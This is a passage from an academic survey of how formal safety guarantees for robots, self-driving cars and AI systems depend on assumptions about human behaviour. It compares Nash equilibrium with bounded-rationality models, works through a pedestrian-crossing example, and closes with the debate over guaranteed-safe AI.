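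Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to uncertainty about what the others will do, and finds that the traditional rules for excluding equilibria don't explain them. Group size matters because of this uncertainty. If each person chooses 7 with probability 0.95, all 14 other members of a group of 15 will do so only 49 per cent of the time. A single partner will do so 95 per cent of the time, and most pairs who played together repeatedly did settle on 7.

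Suppose effort in the game represents care, and a plant is only as safe as its least careful shift. A proof that everyone is careful in some equilibrium is then weak evidence that the plant is safe, and crews may become less careful with experience.

### Payoff changes that leave the equilibrium alone

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) compared pairs of games that people played only once. In one version of each game, people behaved much as the equilibrium predicts. Changing the payoffs produced a large gap between prediction and behaviour.

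In one pair of experiments, two travellers each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever claimed less also gets a bonus paid by the other. For any bonus above 1 cent, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, because each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Nearly 80 per cent of people claimed the minimum when the bonus was 180 cents, but nearly 80 per cent claimed the maximum when it was 5 cents.

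In another game, the first player gets 80 cents if the two players choose the same side and 40 cents if they don't, and the second player gets the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed only what the first player gets when both choose left.

| First player's payoff when both choose left | First player chooses left: equilibrium | First player chooses left: observed | Second player chooses left: equilibrium | Second player chooses left: observed |
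|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, the first player's odds of choosing each action depend only on the second player's payoffs, as in the randomised equilibrium of the crossing example. Changing the first player's own payoffs therefore leaves those odds the same. In the laboratory, however, people in that role favoured the action that gave them the higher payoff.

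These results suggest that if a crash became worse for real pedestrians, they would step out less often, making the crossing safer than the equilibrium predicts. Conversely, a softer bumper that makes crashes less harmful could lead people to step out more often, which a proof based on the equilibrium would miss.

### Three models of imperfect players

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give exact definitions of the main alternatives to equilibrium. Level-k models assume that people take only a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, with equal odds, and a level-k player chooses a best response to level k − 1, apart from occasional errors. If αₖ is the share of people at level k and πₖ(a) is the probability that they choose action a, the prediction is

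**P(a) = Σₖ αₖ · πₖ(a).**

In a cognitive hierarchy, a player at level m chooses a best response to everyone at lower levels, in proportion to their numbers:

**πₘ is a best response to Σ_{l<m} f(l) · π_l / Σ_{l<m} f(l), where f(l) = e^(−τ) · τ^l / l!**

The single parameter τ is the average number of steps of reasoning.

Quantal response drops the limit on reasoning but lets people make mistakes, especially cheap ones:

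**P(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · u(b))**

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a. People choose at random if λ = 0, and approach the best response as λ grows. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds this way to how the others actually behave. The planner that merged in front of human drivers used the same formula to model the drivers' choices.

At the one-shot crossing, a level-1 pedestrian waits because they expect the other side to go half the time, and a level-2 pedestrian goes because they expect the other side to wait. Suppose that 20 per cent of people are at level 0, 50 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, and that they make no other errors. Then 40 per cent of people go, and when two people from this population meet, they crash 16 per cent of the time.

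The cognitive hierarchy gives a different result. A level-2 player expects some people to choose at random, and with these payoffs even a 2.9 per cent chance that the other side goes makes waiting better. With τ = 1.5, a value earlier researchers recommended, everyone above level 0 waits and two people crash about once in 80 encounters. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's data, τ is between 0.51 and 0.59. With τ = 0.55, there are more level-0 players and the crash rate rises to one in 12.

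Quantal response is just as sensitive to its parameter λ. A pedestrian who knows that the car will go loses 101 by stepping out instead of waiting. With λ = 0.1, the pedestrian steps out about once in 24,000 encounters, but with λ = 0.05, once in 157.

None of these crash rates is realistic, partly because no group of pedestrians chooses at random at the kerb. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) is about better starting points than random choice.

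### Which model predicts best

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested the models on ten published sets of experiments, covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to people's choices in the remaining games.

In 82 per cent of the games, at least one person chose an action that no Nash equilibrium allows, so the theory gave the data a probability of zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore added a rate of random errors to make the comparison possible, but Nash equilibrium still did worse than every behavioural model on eight of the ten data sets. Even when they chose the best-fitting equilibrium with hindsight, it usually did worse than the leading model.

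That model was quantal level-k, which combines a few steps of reasoning with quantal errors. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy without quantal errors performed about equally well on most of the sets, but they can give very different crash rates. So a good score on ordinary games doesn't validate a model's estimate of a rare, dangerous event.

For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two options per player. Each participant played 20 games against changing opponents, with no feedback. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices and used it as a benchmark for other models. A model's completeness is its improvement over random prediction divided by the network's improvement.

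| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, quantal errors, risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, with separate beliefs about others' errors | 86% |
| The same, with error rates that depend on the game | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning that also depends on the game | 97% |

The 22 per cent figure overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices. It reflects only how well the predictions tracked differences between games, according to the study's 2024 preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, which put the figure at 24 per cent. Nash equilibrium's mean squared error was 0.163, almost twice the 0.088 for predicting random play. The theory often predicts that everyone will do the same thing, which produces large errors when many people don't.

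The jump from 86 to 96 per cent matters most for a verifier, because it shows that people's error rate varies. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the researchers' complexity index. The index explained only about a third of the variation in the estimated error rate. A designer who measures λ in one situation therefore can't simply use it in another.

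Language models cannot yet replace human participants. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that leading models can play repeated rock-paper-scissors with deeper strategies than people use. A system tested only against these models could face opponents that are cleverer than people in some ways and less erratic in others.

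### Markets and professionals

The best evidence for equilibrium comes from markets. In classroom experiments that Vernon Smith published in 1962, buyers and sellers called out offers, each knowing only what the item was worth to them. Within a few rounds, prices came close to the level at which supply equals demand. Nagel also cites an experiment in four countries in which several buyers competed for one seller's item. Play started far from equilibrium and then approached it.

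In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated traders who made random offers, limited only by a ban on trading at a loss. These traders still captured nearly all the possible gains, mostly because of the market's rules, so high gains in a market don't show that its traders are rational. A designer can likewise choose rules under which even careless choices lead to a safe result.

Professional athletes have years of practice at zero-sum games, such as choosing where to aim a penalty kick. In 2008, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that Spanish professional footballers played unfamiliar laboratory games by randomising almost exactly as theory predicts. But Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found in 2010 that American footballers, professional poker players and bridge players did no better than students. In the same year, John Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data and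 found that the professionals' play did not fit the theory.

Tests of the centipede game also produced conflicting results. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that chess players usually stopped on the first move. Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff found that chess players almost never did. Many of their players solved a different game that requires reasoning backwards, so skill at one game doesn't reliably carry over to another.

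In a zero-sum game, these failures can't hurt a system that plays its own optimal strategy, because an opponent's mistakes can only improve the result. The guarantee fails if the game isn't really zero-sum.

### Human attackers

Security services have used leader–follower games to plan patrols. The defender commits to a random schedule, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. The defender and the attacker may value the targets differently, so the game need not be zero-sum, and an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender.

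Suppose that the schedule leaves an attacker indifferent between two targets, and that the defender would lose an average of 1 from an attack on the first and 10 from an attack on the second. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker picks the first, so the expected loss is 1. If one attacker in five picks the second, the expected loss is 2.8.

Pita, Jain and colleagues tested this weakness in *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games* (2010). In their experiments, 218 volunteers played attackers in 2,960 games, across four settings based on a security system at Los Angeles airport. One defence was designed for perfectly rational attackers. Another was designed for attackers who might choose any target nearly as good as the best, and who think the guards are spread more evenly than they are when they have seen little of the schedule. The second defence earned significantly more.

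Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues then got better results by planning against quantal responses. Pita and colleagues did better still in 2012 with a defence that limited how much any mistake by the attackers could hurt the defender, without trying to predict those mistakes. This is encouraging for verifiers, since such a limit doesn't depend on an estimate of λ. But the attackers in these experiments were volunteers playing for a few dollars, while terrorists may study a target for months or not care about being caught.

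### Cooperative machines

In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues asked people to play one-shot games with either another person or an AI system. The nine experiments included the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, which has the same structure as the crossing example. People expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a human would, but were less willing to cooperate in return, apparently because they felt freer to take advantage of it and not because they feared it.

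This supports Millard-Ball's prediction that pedestrians will exploit cars that yield. If such a car has room to stop, this mainly causes delay. The danger is greater for machines that rely on people to cooperate in return, like the dining hall robot whose plan assumed that diners would make room.

In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found this effect among participants in the United States, but participants in Japan treated machines much as they treated people. A self-driving car that works well in Tokyo might therefore get stuck in Phoenix. One-shot games can't show whether exploitation fades with practice or grows as people learn that the cars reliably yield.

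### From students to operators and road users

Many participants in these experiments were students, and their background can matter. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that one of the two sets of experiments on which Nash equilibrium did comparatively well used final-year students of finance and accounting. Operators know their equipment far better than a volunteer knows a new payoff table, so on routine tasks with clear feedback they should resemble participants in the later rounds. In a rare emergency, however, even an experienced operator may be facing the situation for the first time.

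Stakes are harder to allow for. In the study by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, the bonus was at most 50 cents and participants could not lose money in any game, so the data include nothing comparable to a crash. The centipede results suggest that larger stakes move people part of the way towards equilibrium, but those experiments only quadrupled payoffs of a few dollars, which is very different from putting a life at risk.

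Recordings of traffic avoid both problems. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, compared models of this kind with about 44,000 decisions by some 4,000 road users at a busy city junction. Nash equilibrium with quantal errors fit best, rather than quantal level-k as in the laboratory. Drivers play this game every day and share the rules of the road, which may be why equilibrium describes them better than it describes beginners. But the equilibrium model still had to include errors, and how well the models performed depended significantly on the situation.

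## Guarantees that allow for bounded rationality

Even experienced road users make errors, so a proof about them should cover some imperfect behaviour. Several methods do this, each with a parameter that sets how much imperfection the proof covers. The proof is useful only if someone can measure the parameter, and it is safer to rely on if a small error in that measurement does little harm.

### Near-best responses

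One method enlarges the set of best responses BR(s) to include strategies that are almost as good. For a tolerance e, the covered behaviour H becomes

**BRₑ(s) = { h : u(s, h) ≥ u(s, h′) − e for every strategy h′ }.**

Suppose the car always goes in the one-shot crossing example. A pedestrian who waits gets 1, and one who goes with probability q gets 1 − 101q on average. The loss is 101q, so H contains every pedestrian with q no greater than e/101. Therefore

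**crash probability ≤ e/101, for e up to 101.**

If e = 0, the pedestrian is perfectly rational and never gets hit. If e = 101, H contains every strategy, and the bound is 1, the worst case. In between, the guarantee weakens gradually as e increases. With e = 1, the bound is about 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent error in e changes the bound by 10 per cent.

If the car always waits, there is no crash for any value of e, but nobody may get across. A pedestrian who never goes loses 3, so the probability that nobody gets across can be as high as e/3, which is one in three when e = 1.

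The bound changes gradually only because e limits the average loss. If e instead limits the loss from each single decision, the car has a perfect guarantee against stepping out up to e = 101 and no guarantee beyond that. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study this second version. Their leader picks the strategy with the highest payoff when the follower chooses whichever near-best response is worst for the leader. They prove that the leader's guaranteed payoff falls from the strong Stackelberg value to the worst-case value as the tolerance grows. In the crossing example, the car's guaranteed payoff stays at 3 until e exceeds 101, then drops to 3/104.

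They also show that the guaranteed payoff changes continuously, without such jumps, as long as e is below a threshold Δ. Each follower action has a largest margin by which the leader can make it better than the alternatives, and Δ is the smallest of these margins. At the crossing, the car can make waiting better than going by 101, but it can make going better than waiting by only 3, so Δ = 3.

The proof suggests a way to add a safety margin by mixing the leader's usual strategy with one that makes the desired response clearly better. A pedestrian is indifferent between waiting and stepping out when the car goes with probability 3/104, or 2.9 per cent. For waiting to be better by at least e, the car must go with probability (3 + e)/104, which is 3.8 per cent for e = 1. Fewer pedestrians should then step out, but those who do are more likely to be hit.

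Finding or even approximating the best robust strategy is NP-hard, though the exact algorithm is fast when the follower has only a few actions. *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (2022) and *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) extend the approach to many followers who are only approximately in equilibrium with each other.

The tolerance covers errors from any cause, including the designer's own. If each payoff in the model is wrong by at most η, a real best response loses at most 2η in the model, so e = 2η covers it. But large errors can push the tolerance close to the worst case. If the crash payoff in our example were −3 (the penalty that fitted Soni and Fox's volunteers) instead of −100, the designer might need a tolerance of 97.

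Measuring e on the street is circular. If the car always goes, e is 101 times the rate at which people step out, so anyone who could measure e would already know the crash rate. The tolerance is useful only if a designer can measure e somewhere harmless and apply that value somewhere dangerous. Laboratory evidence that error rates vary from game to game is a reason to doubt that the value would carry over.

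### Quantal responses

A near-best guarantee covers every strategy within the tolerance, while a quantal response assigns each mistake a probability. When the car always goes, a pedestrian with precision λ steps out with probability

**q = 1 / (1 + exp(101λ)).**

| Precision λ | Encounters that end in a crash | Pedestrian's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 9 | 11.8 |
| 0.04 | 1 in 58 | 1.7 |
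| 0.05 | 1 in 157 | 0.64 |
| 0.06 | 1 in 429 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 24,000 | 0.004 |

When λ is around 0.05, a 20 per cent error in it changes the crash rate by a factor of almost three in either direction. Researchers can estimate λ from recorded choices, but most of those choices involve small losses, and the formula extrapolates exponentially to large ones. A safety claim that relies on a point estimate of λ can therefore be badly wrong.

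The two methods can be combined. In a choice between two options, a quantal player with precision λ loses at most about 0.28/λ on average, however large the stakes. For λ = 0.05 this limit is 5.6, which gives a near-best bound of 5.5 per cent on the crash rate. The bound is almost nine times the quantal prediction, but it also holds for people who don't follow the quantal formula, provided their average loss is no more than 5.6.

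Checking a system against a quantal player can be straightforward. Once the car's strategy is fixed, the pedestrian's choices have known probabilities, and a probabilistic model checker can analyse the resulting model. *EvoQRE* (2026) defines quantal responses for traffic games with many steps, using the expected future payoff of each action, and applies them to simulation. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses quantal responses to train agents. Dedicated proof methods for quantal or level-k players do not seem to exist yet.

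### Coalitions and arbitrary players

In a system with many people, a designer may expect most of them to follow the plan and a few to do anything at all. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced equilibria for this situation in 2006. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which describes a tool for checking such properties, defines them as follows:

- A plan is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can deviate together in a way that benefits any of its members.
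- A plan is t-immune if no group of up to t players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever the group does.

A (k, t)-robust plan has both properties.

Suppose five operators decide by majority vote whether to shut down a plant. The plan is for everyone to vote for a shutdown when the alarm sounds, but each operator would earn a bonus if the plant kept running. The plan is 2-resilient and 2-immune because two operators cannot change the result, whether they want the bonus or vote at random. Three operators could keep the plant running, even if two want the bonus and the third votes at random, so a designer should consider both kinds of deviation at once.

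Like a limit on the number of operator errors, this kind of guarantee fails as soon as more people deviate than it allows. We can estimate how likely that is. If each of five operators independently ignores the plan in one of every 100 alarms, three or more will do so in about one of every 100,000. If all five had the same faulty training, it could happen far more often.

The crossing has no such redundancy, and none of the equilibria in the one-shot game is 1-immune. In the equilibrium where the car goes and the pedestrian waits, for example, a pedestrian who steps out instead lowers the car's payoff from 3 to −100. "Both wait" is 1-immune, but it is not an equilibrium, since either side would gain by going.

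Brice studies a weaker requirement, the strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members. "The car goes and the pedestrian waits" meets this requirement, because a pedestrian who steps out is hurt too. The guarantee therefore covers malicious people who look after themselves, but not reckless ones.

### Strategies simple enough for people

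Alternating-time temporal logic counts a customer as able to buy a ticket even if the only way to do so is a plan with millions of rules. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Natural Strategic Ability*, propose a version for people, NatATL, which limits how complicated a strategy may be. A natural strategy is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the person follows the first rule whose condition holds. The complexity of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. The formula

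**⟨⟨customer⟩⟩^≤10 F ticket**

means that the customer has a strategy of complexity at most 10 that eventually gets them a ticket, whatever everyone else does.

Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone (2020), in *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols*, applied this to vVote, an electronic system used in the 2014 election in the Australian state of Victoria. After the election, voters can check online that the system recorded their vote correctly. The researchers wrote out strategies for voters by hand:

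| Voter's strategy | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Vote, then check the record online as a single action | 15 |
| The same, with two optional checks at the polling station | 21 |
| Vote, then check the serial number and the preferences separately | 17 |
| Vote, then compare both symbol by symbol | 29 |

To confirm that each strategy works, they deleted every voter action that contradicts it from the model and ran the model checker UPPAAL, which took at most a few seconds. With a ten-symbol serial number and ten candidates, the symbol-by-symbol strategy takes 51 steps, which many voters would probably not finish.

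The complexity of a written strategy is easy to calculate, but the number depends on the model. The first, third and fourth strategies in the table describe much the same behaviour in increasing detail, and their scores range from 15 to 29. The measure also ignores how hard each action is, so a criminal's strategy of infecting a voting machine and replacing a vote has a complexity of only 6 and looks easier than voting.

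NatATL can support two kinds of claim. A positive claim, such as the one about tickets, states that a coalition has a simple plan that works whatever people outside the coalition do. It does not show that customers will find the plan or follow it. A negative claim states that no plan of complexity up to k achieves something bad. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano suggest that a vote-selling scheme might be harmless if it requires a plan of complexity above 50, because most voters could not follow it or would not trust the buyer. This guarantee fails if someone writes an app that follows the scheme for the voters.

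Limiting the complexity of strategies excludes elaborate attacks, but it doesn't help at the crossing. The most reckless pedestrian's strategy, "always go", has a complexity of 1, which makes it one of the simplest, so a complexity limit still allows it.

According to Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, the limit also makes rational verification much easier in theory. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) presents a tool for NatATL. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* explains that the bottleneck in practice is the search for a simple enough strategy, because the number of candidates grows quickly with k. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)* (2025) adds costs for actions and imprecise perception, which makes the strategies more realistic.

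### Attitudes to risk

People can also depart from the usual model because they don't maximise their average payoff. Brice gives the example of a choice between €1 for certain and a lottery that pays €40 one time in 40. The averages are equal, but someone who urgently needs €1 will take it, and a gambler may prefer the lottery. To represent such preferences, Brice replaces the average of a random payoff X with its entropic risk measure:

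**−(1/ρ) · ln E[exp(−ρX)]**

A positive ρ gives more weight to bad outcomes, which makes the player cautious, and a negative ρ gives more weight to good ones. As ρ approaches zero, the measure approaches the ordinary average. In a risk-sensitive equilibrium, no player can increase their measure by deviating alone.

Suppose the car goes with probability p. A pedestrian with ρ = 0 steps out if p is below 2.9 per cent. With ρ = 0.05 the threshold falls to 0.09 per cent, and with ρ = −0.05 it rises to 13 per cent. A car that goes 5 per cent of the time would deter the first two pedestrians but not the third. If the car always goes, the outcome is certain, and all three wait.

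Economists can estimate ρ by offering people lotteries, but its value depends on the units of payoff, and people's choices about money are a poor guide to how they treat the risk of injury. For one pedestrian, a proof can fail suddenly when ρ crosses the value at which stepping out becomes attractive, while across a population with varied attitudes to risk, the failure rate changes more gradually.

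Brice pays special attention to extreme pessimists, who consider only the worst outcome that has any chance of happening, and extreme optimists, who consider only the best. Brice suggests pessimism as a model of systems that must be completely secure, and optimism as a model of hackers who can keep trying until they succeed. In *Finding equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025) prove that when all players are extreme optimists, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in a given range. The same problem is undecidable when players go by ordinary averages. Neither extreme is realistic for pedestrians, because the optimist steps out unless the car is certain to go, and the pessimist stays put if there is any chance that it will.

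### Adjusting confidence while the robot moves

A robot that watches someone for several seconds can estimate a parameter from what it sees instead of relying on a fixed value. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) start from a quantal model of a person walking to a goal. They interpret its precision, β, as a measure of how well the model fits the person, not of how rational the person is. For example, someone who walks around a spill that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, even though the model fits them badly.

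The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β. After each observed action u in position x, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

**new b(β) = P(u | x, β) · b(β) / Σ_β′ P(u | x, β′) · b(β′)**

Suppose there are only two values, and the robot initially gives the high one a probability of 90 per cent. The person then turns sharply, which has a probability of 2 per cent under the high value and 20 per cent under the low one. The probability of the high value falls to 47 per cent, and after a second such turn to 8 per cent. The predicted positions spread out, and the robot keeps further away. The method also gradually discounts old observations, so confidence can recover.

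The planner rejects any path with an estimated collision probability above 1 per cent. It treats the robot's own motion more strictly, allowing for the worst possible deviation from the planned path. This gives a probabilistic guarantee about the person and a worst-case guarantee about the robot.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying among them. They compared the method with planners that kept β fixed at a low or high value.

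- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three planners did about equally well.
- When people walked around a spill the robot didn't know about, the adaptive planner generally kept further away from them and also reached its goal sooner.
- When people headed for a goal the robot didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster.

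The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated drone, so the test doesn't show how they would behave around a real one. Fisac and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real drone flying near a person.

To save time, the planner treats the highest collision probability at any single moment as the risk of the whole path, so the true risk can exceed the 1 per cent limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic. If a path had ten independent moments with a risk of 1 per cent each, the total would be almost 10 per cent. Frequent replanning reduces this problem. A more basic limitation is that the robot lowers its confidence only after someone has done something unexpected. If a pedestrian stands still at the kerb, as predicted, and then steps out, the robot may have no time to adjust.

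### Covering every likely action

The update can also mislead the robot when none of its hypotheses is right. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that expects a person to walk to one of two goals, when the person is heading for a point between them. In their simulation, a standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space straight ahead of the person, and the robot collided with them.

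Their alternative uses probabilities only to decide which actions to consider. If z is the person's position together with the robot's current beliefs, the allowed actions are

**U(z) = { u : P(u | z) ≥ δ }.**

The robot treats these actions as equally possible, computes every position the person could reach through them, and avoids those positions. The calculation also tracks how each action would change the robot's beliefs, and therefore which actions count at the next step. With δ = 0, every action counts and the result is the worst-case reachable set. Raising δ shrinks the set and makes the robot less cautious.

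The predicted set is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach through actions with a likelihood of at least δ, provided that the robot's beliefs also give each of those actions a likelihood of at least δ. The robot's probabilities can therefore be quite wrong as long as they separate likely actions from unlikely ones. In the example with two goals, the set still included walking straight ahead even with δ = 0.2, and the robot passed safely. Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated this with a real TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) and a human participant, but they report no failure rate.

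The same calculation can show how long a robot should remain cautious. In one example, the robot starts 90 per cent sure that a person is moving at random, when the person is walking more or less straight. The robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of the truth, depending on how informative the person's movements are. Until then, it can plan for both possibilities.

The designer chooses δ, and can use recorded walks to check how often people take actions the robot would have excluded. Small exclusions add up. A 1 per cent chance of an excluded action at each step becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one over 100 independent steps. Many of these departures would be harmless, but the proof no longer covers the person after the first departure.

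## Does an equilibrium assumption support a safety guarantee?

A proof stops applying to a person as soon as they do something outside the covered behaviour H. Anyone who holds that only a worst-case proof, where H contains everything people could do, counts as a safety guarantee must argue against equilibrium proofs and also show that worst-case proofs don't share their weakness.

### The argument against equilibrium

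The first argument has three premises:

1. A safety guarantee must cover the behaviour that people will actually show.
2. People depart from equilibrium.
3. Some of these departures cause harm.

If all three are true, a proof that covers only equilibrium play is not a safety guarantee.

There is strong evidence that people depart from equilibrium, both in the laboratory and in traffic. Even if practice brings people closer to equilibrium, this does little to support a safety guarantee when a single departure can kill someone.

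Departures from equilibrium cause harm in some systems but not others. In the crossing example, the car that always goes and the car that always waits both pass an equilibrium check, but only the car that goes would hit a pedestrian who made a mistake. A verifier can distinguish them by repeating the check with mistakes allowed. If the system is still safe, its safety does not depend on the equilibrium assumption.

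Brice and colleagues argue that a guarantee usually has to cover only cases where the agents around a system act in line with their own objectives. This is reasonable for a payment protocol, whose designer is not at fault if a user deliberately throws money away. It is much less convincing for physical harm, because a pedestrian who misjudges a car acts against their own objectives and can be injured.

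They also argue that modelling how a person behaves may be difficult or impossible, while identifying the person's high-level objectives may be easier. For example, we know without an experiment that pedestrians want to cross the road and don't want to be hit. But an equilibrium also depends on how much each objective matters and on what people believe about each other. Soni and Fox knew what their volunteers wanted and still got the crash penalty wrong. The argument therefore supports methods that need only a list of goals, such as Pareto-rational verification, more than methods that need exact payoffs.

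Aims have another advantage over recorded behaviour because they probably change less when a new system arrives. Pedestrians who learn that cars always stop will cross differently, but they will still want the same things. This makes equilibrium analysis a good way to look for failures. If a system fails in some equilibrium, and the payoffs are roughly right, people may have a lasting reason to behave in a way that causes the failure. Passing the check is weaker evidence of safety, because the check leaves out everyone who errs, misunderstands the system or has other aims.

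### The argument against insisting on the worst case

The second argument has two premises:

1. Many useful systems have no strategy that is safe against every human act.
2. A worst-case proof considers only the acts on a list that the designer chose.

It concludes that worst-case proofs are conditional too, so they cannot be the only sound choice.

The pilot who can always crash the plane is enough to establish the first premise. A defender of worst-case methods can reply that a weak proof doesn't become stronger because a strong one is unavailable. If nothing can stop a pilot from crashing the plane, the designer should say that the flight's safety depends on the pilot. The designer can also change the system instead of the assumption, for example by making cars drive slowly near pedestrians or by building a fence. These are often good ideas, but people who refused to depend on each other's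 cooperation at all would have to give up aircraft and most road traffic.

The premise about the list is also true, since the car that waits was provably safe only until the model allowed pedestrians to walk into it. However, some conditions are much easier to check than others. "No pedestrian runs faster than 13 metres per second" is a claim about human bodies, so it holds whatever people want and will not change when they get used to the car. "Pedestrians give way to cars that don't stop" is a claim about motives and beliefs, and it could become false within months. A designer who is unsure of the running speed can also assume a higher one, which only makes the proof more cautious, whereas adding options to a model can make an equilibrium proof unsound.

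So the second argument shows that every proof about people has the form A → φ, where A is an assumption about what they do. It doesn't show that all such assumptions are equally safe to rely on, since that depends on how often each one fails.

### Putting a number on the assumption

Harm can occur either while A holds or when it fails. Therefore

**P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(A fails).**

A proof can make the first term zero or very small, but it doesn't affect the second. Suppose the car always goes, and A is the assumption that the pedestrian plays the equilibrium response, which is to wait. The second term is then the share of pedestrians who step out, which we can learn only by observing them.

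If A fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, a designer needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent when p is exactly one in a million:

**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000.**

By the 3/n rule for rare errors, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million requires about three million encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number required rises to about 4.7 million.

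Dalrymple and colleagues give a looser version of this reasoning. They conclude that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This "probably" is weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

A failure rate of one in a million encounters may also be too high. If 5,000 cars each meet 200 pedestrians a day, the fleet has a million encounters a day and, at that rate, one failure a day on average. To support a claim of less than one failure a year, the designer needs about 1.1 billion encounters without a failure, which would take the fleet three years to collect. A larger fleet collects data faster but has to meet a stricter limit per encounter, so a fleet of any size needs three years.

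Many failures of A are harmless, so a tighter bound is P(A fails) times the probability that a failure leads to harm. Suppose pedestrians break the assumption once in a thousand encounters, and one violation in a thousand injures someone. The injury rate is then one in a million encounters. But showing that fewer than one violation in a thousand causes injury takes about 3,000 violations without an injury, which would take the cars about three million encounters to collect. Splitting the problem saves data only if the designer can study violations separately, by staging them on a test track or by proving that the car can cope with them.

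### Why earlier data may not apply

These calculations assume that people will behave after deployment as they did during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would invalidate the estimate from the million miles. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similar point about robots, whose paths affect how people react and whose surroundings change during their working lives. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) adds that social surroundings can change abruptly and may include adversaries.

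Suppose test cars meet three million pedestrians and nobody steps out, because nobody yet knows that the cars always stop. Later, one pedestrian in a hundred learns this and steps out in one encounter in a hundred. The failure rate is now one in 10,000, a hundred times the bound that the test supported. A longer test would not have revealed this unless the same people had met the cars often enough to adapt.

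Equilibrium analysis can help because it suggests what people might learn to do. A designer could require the system to be safe both with people as they behave now and with people who respond perfectly to it. But a system can pass both checks and still fail when only some people have adapted.

### People in guaranteed-safe AI

The same disagreement also appears in the debate about guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues, who would list a set of possible behaviours for each person, accept that a single system may combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of the social world. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

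In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nothing about the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats from AI involve people, so strong guarantees against them would require precise models of human bodies and minds.

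Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers that a model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Agustín Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm.

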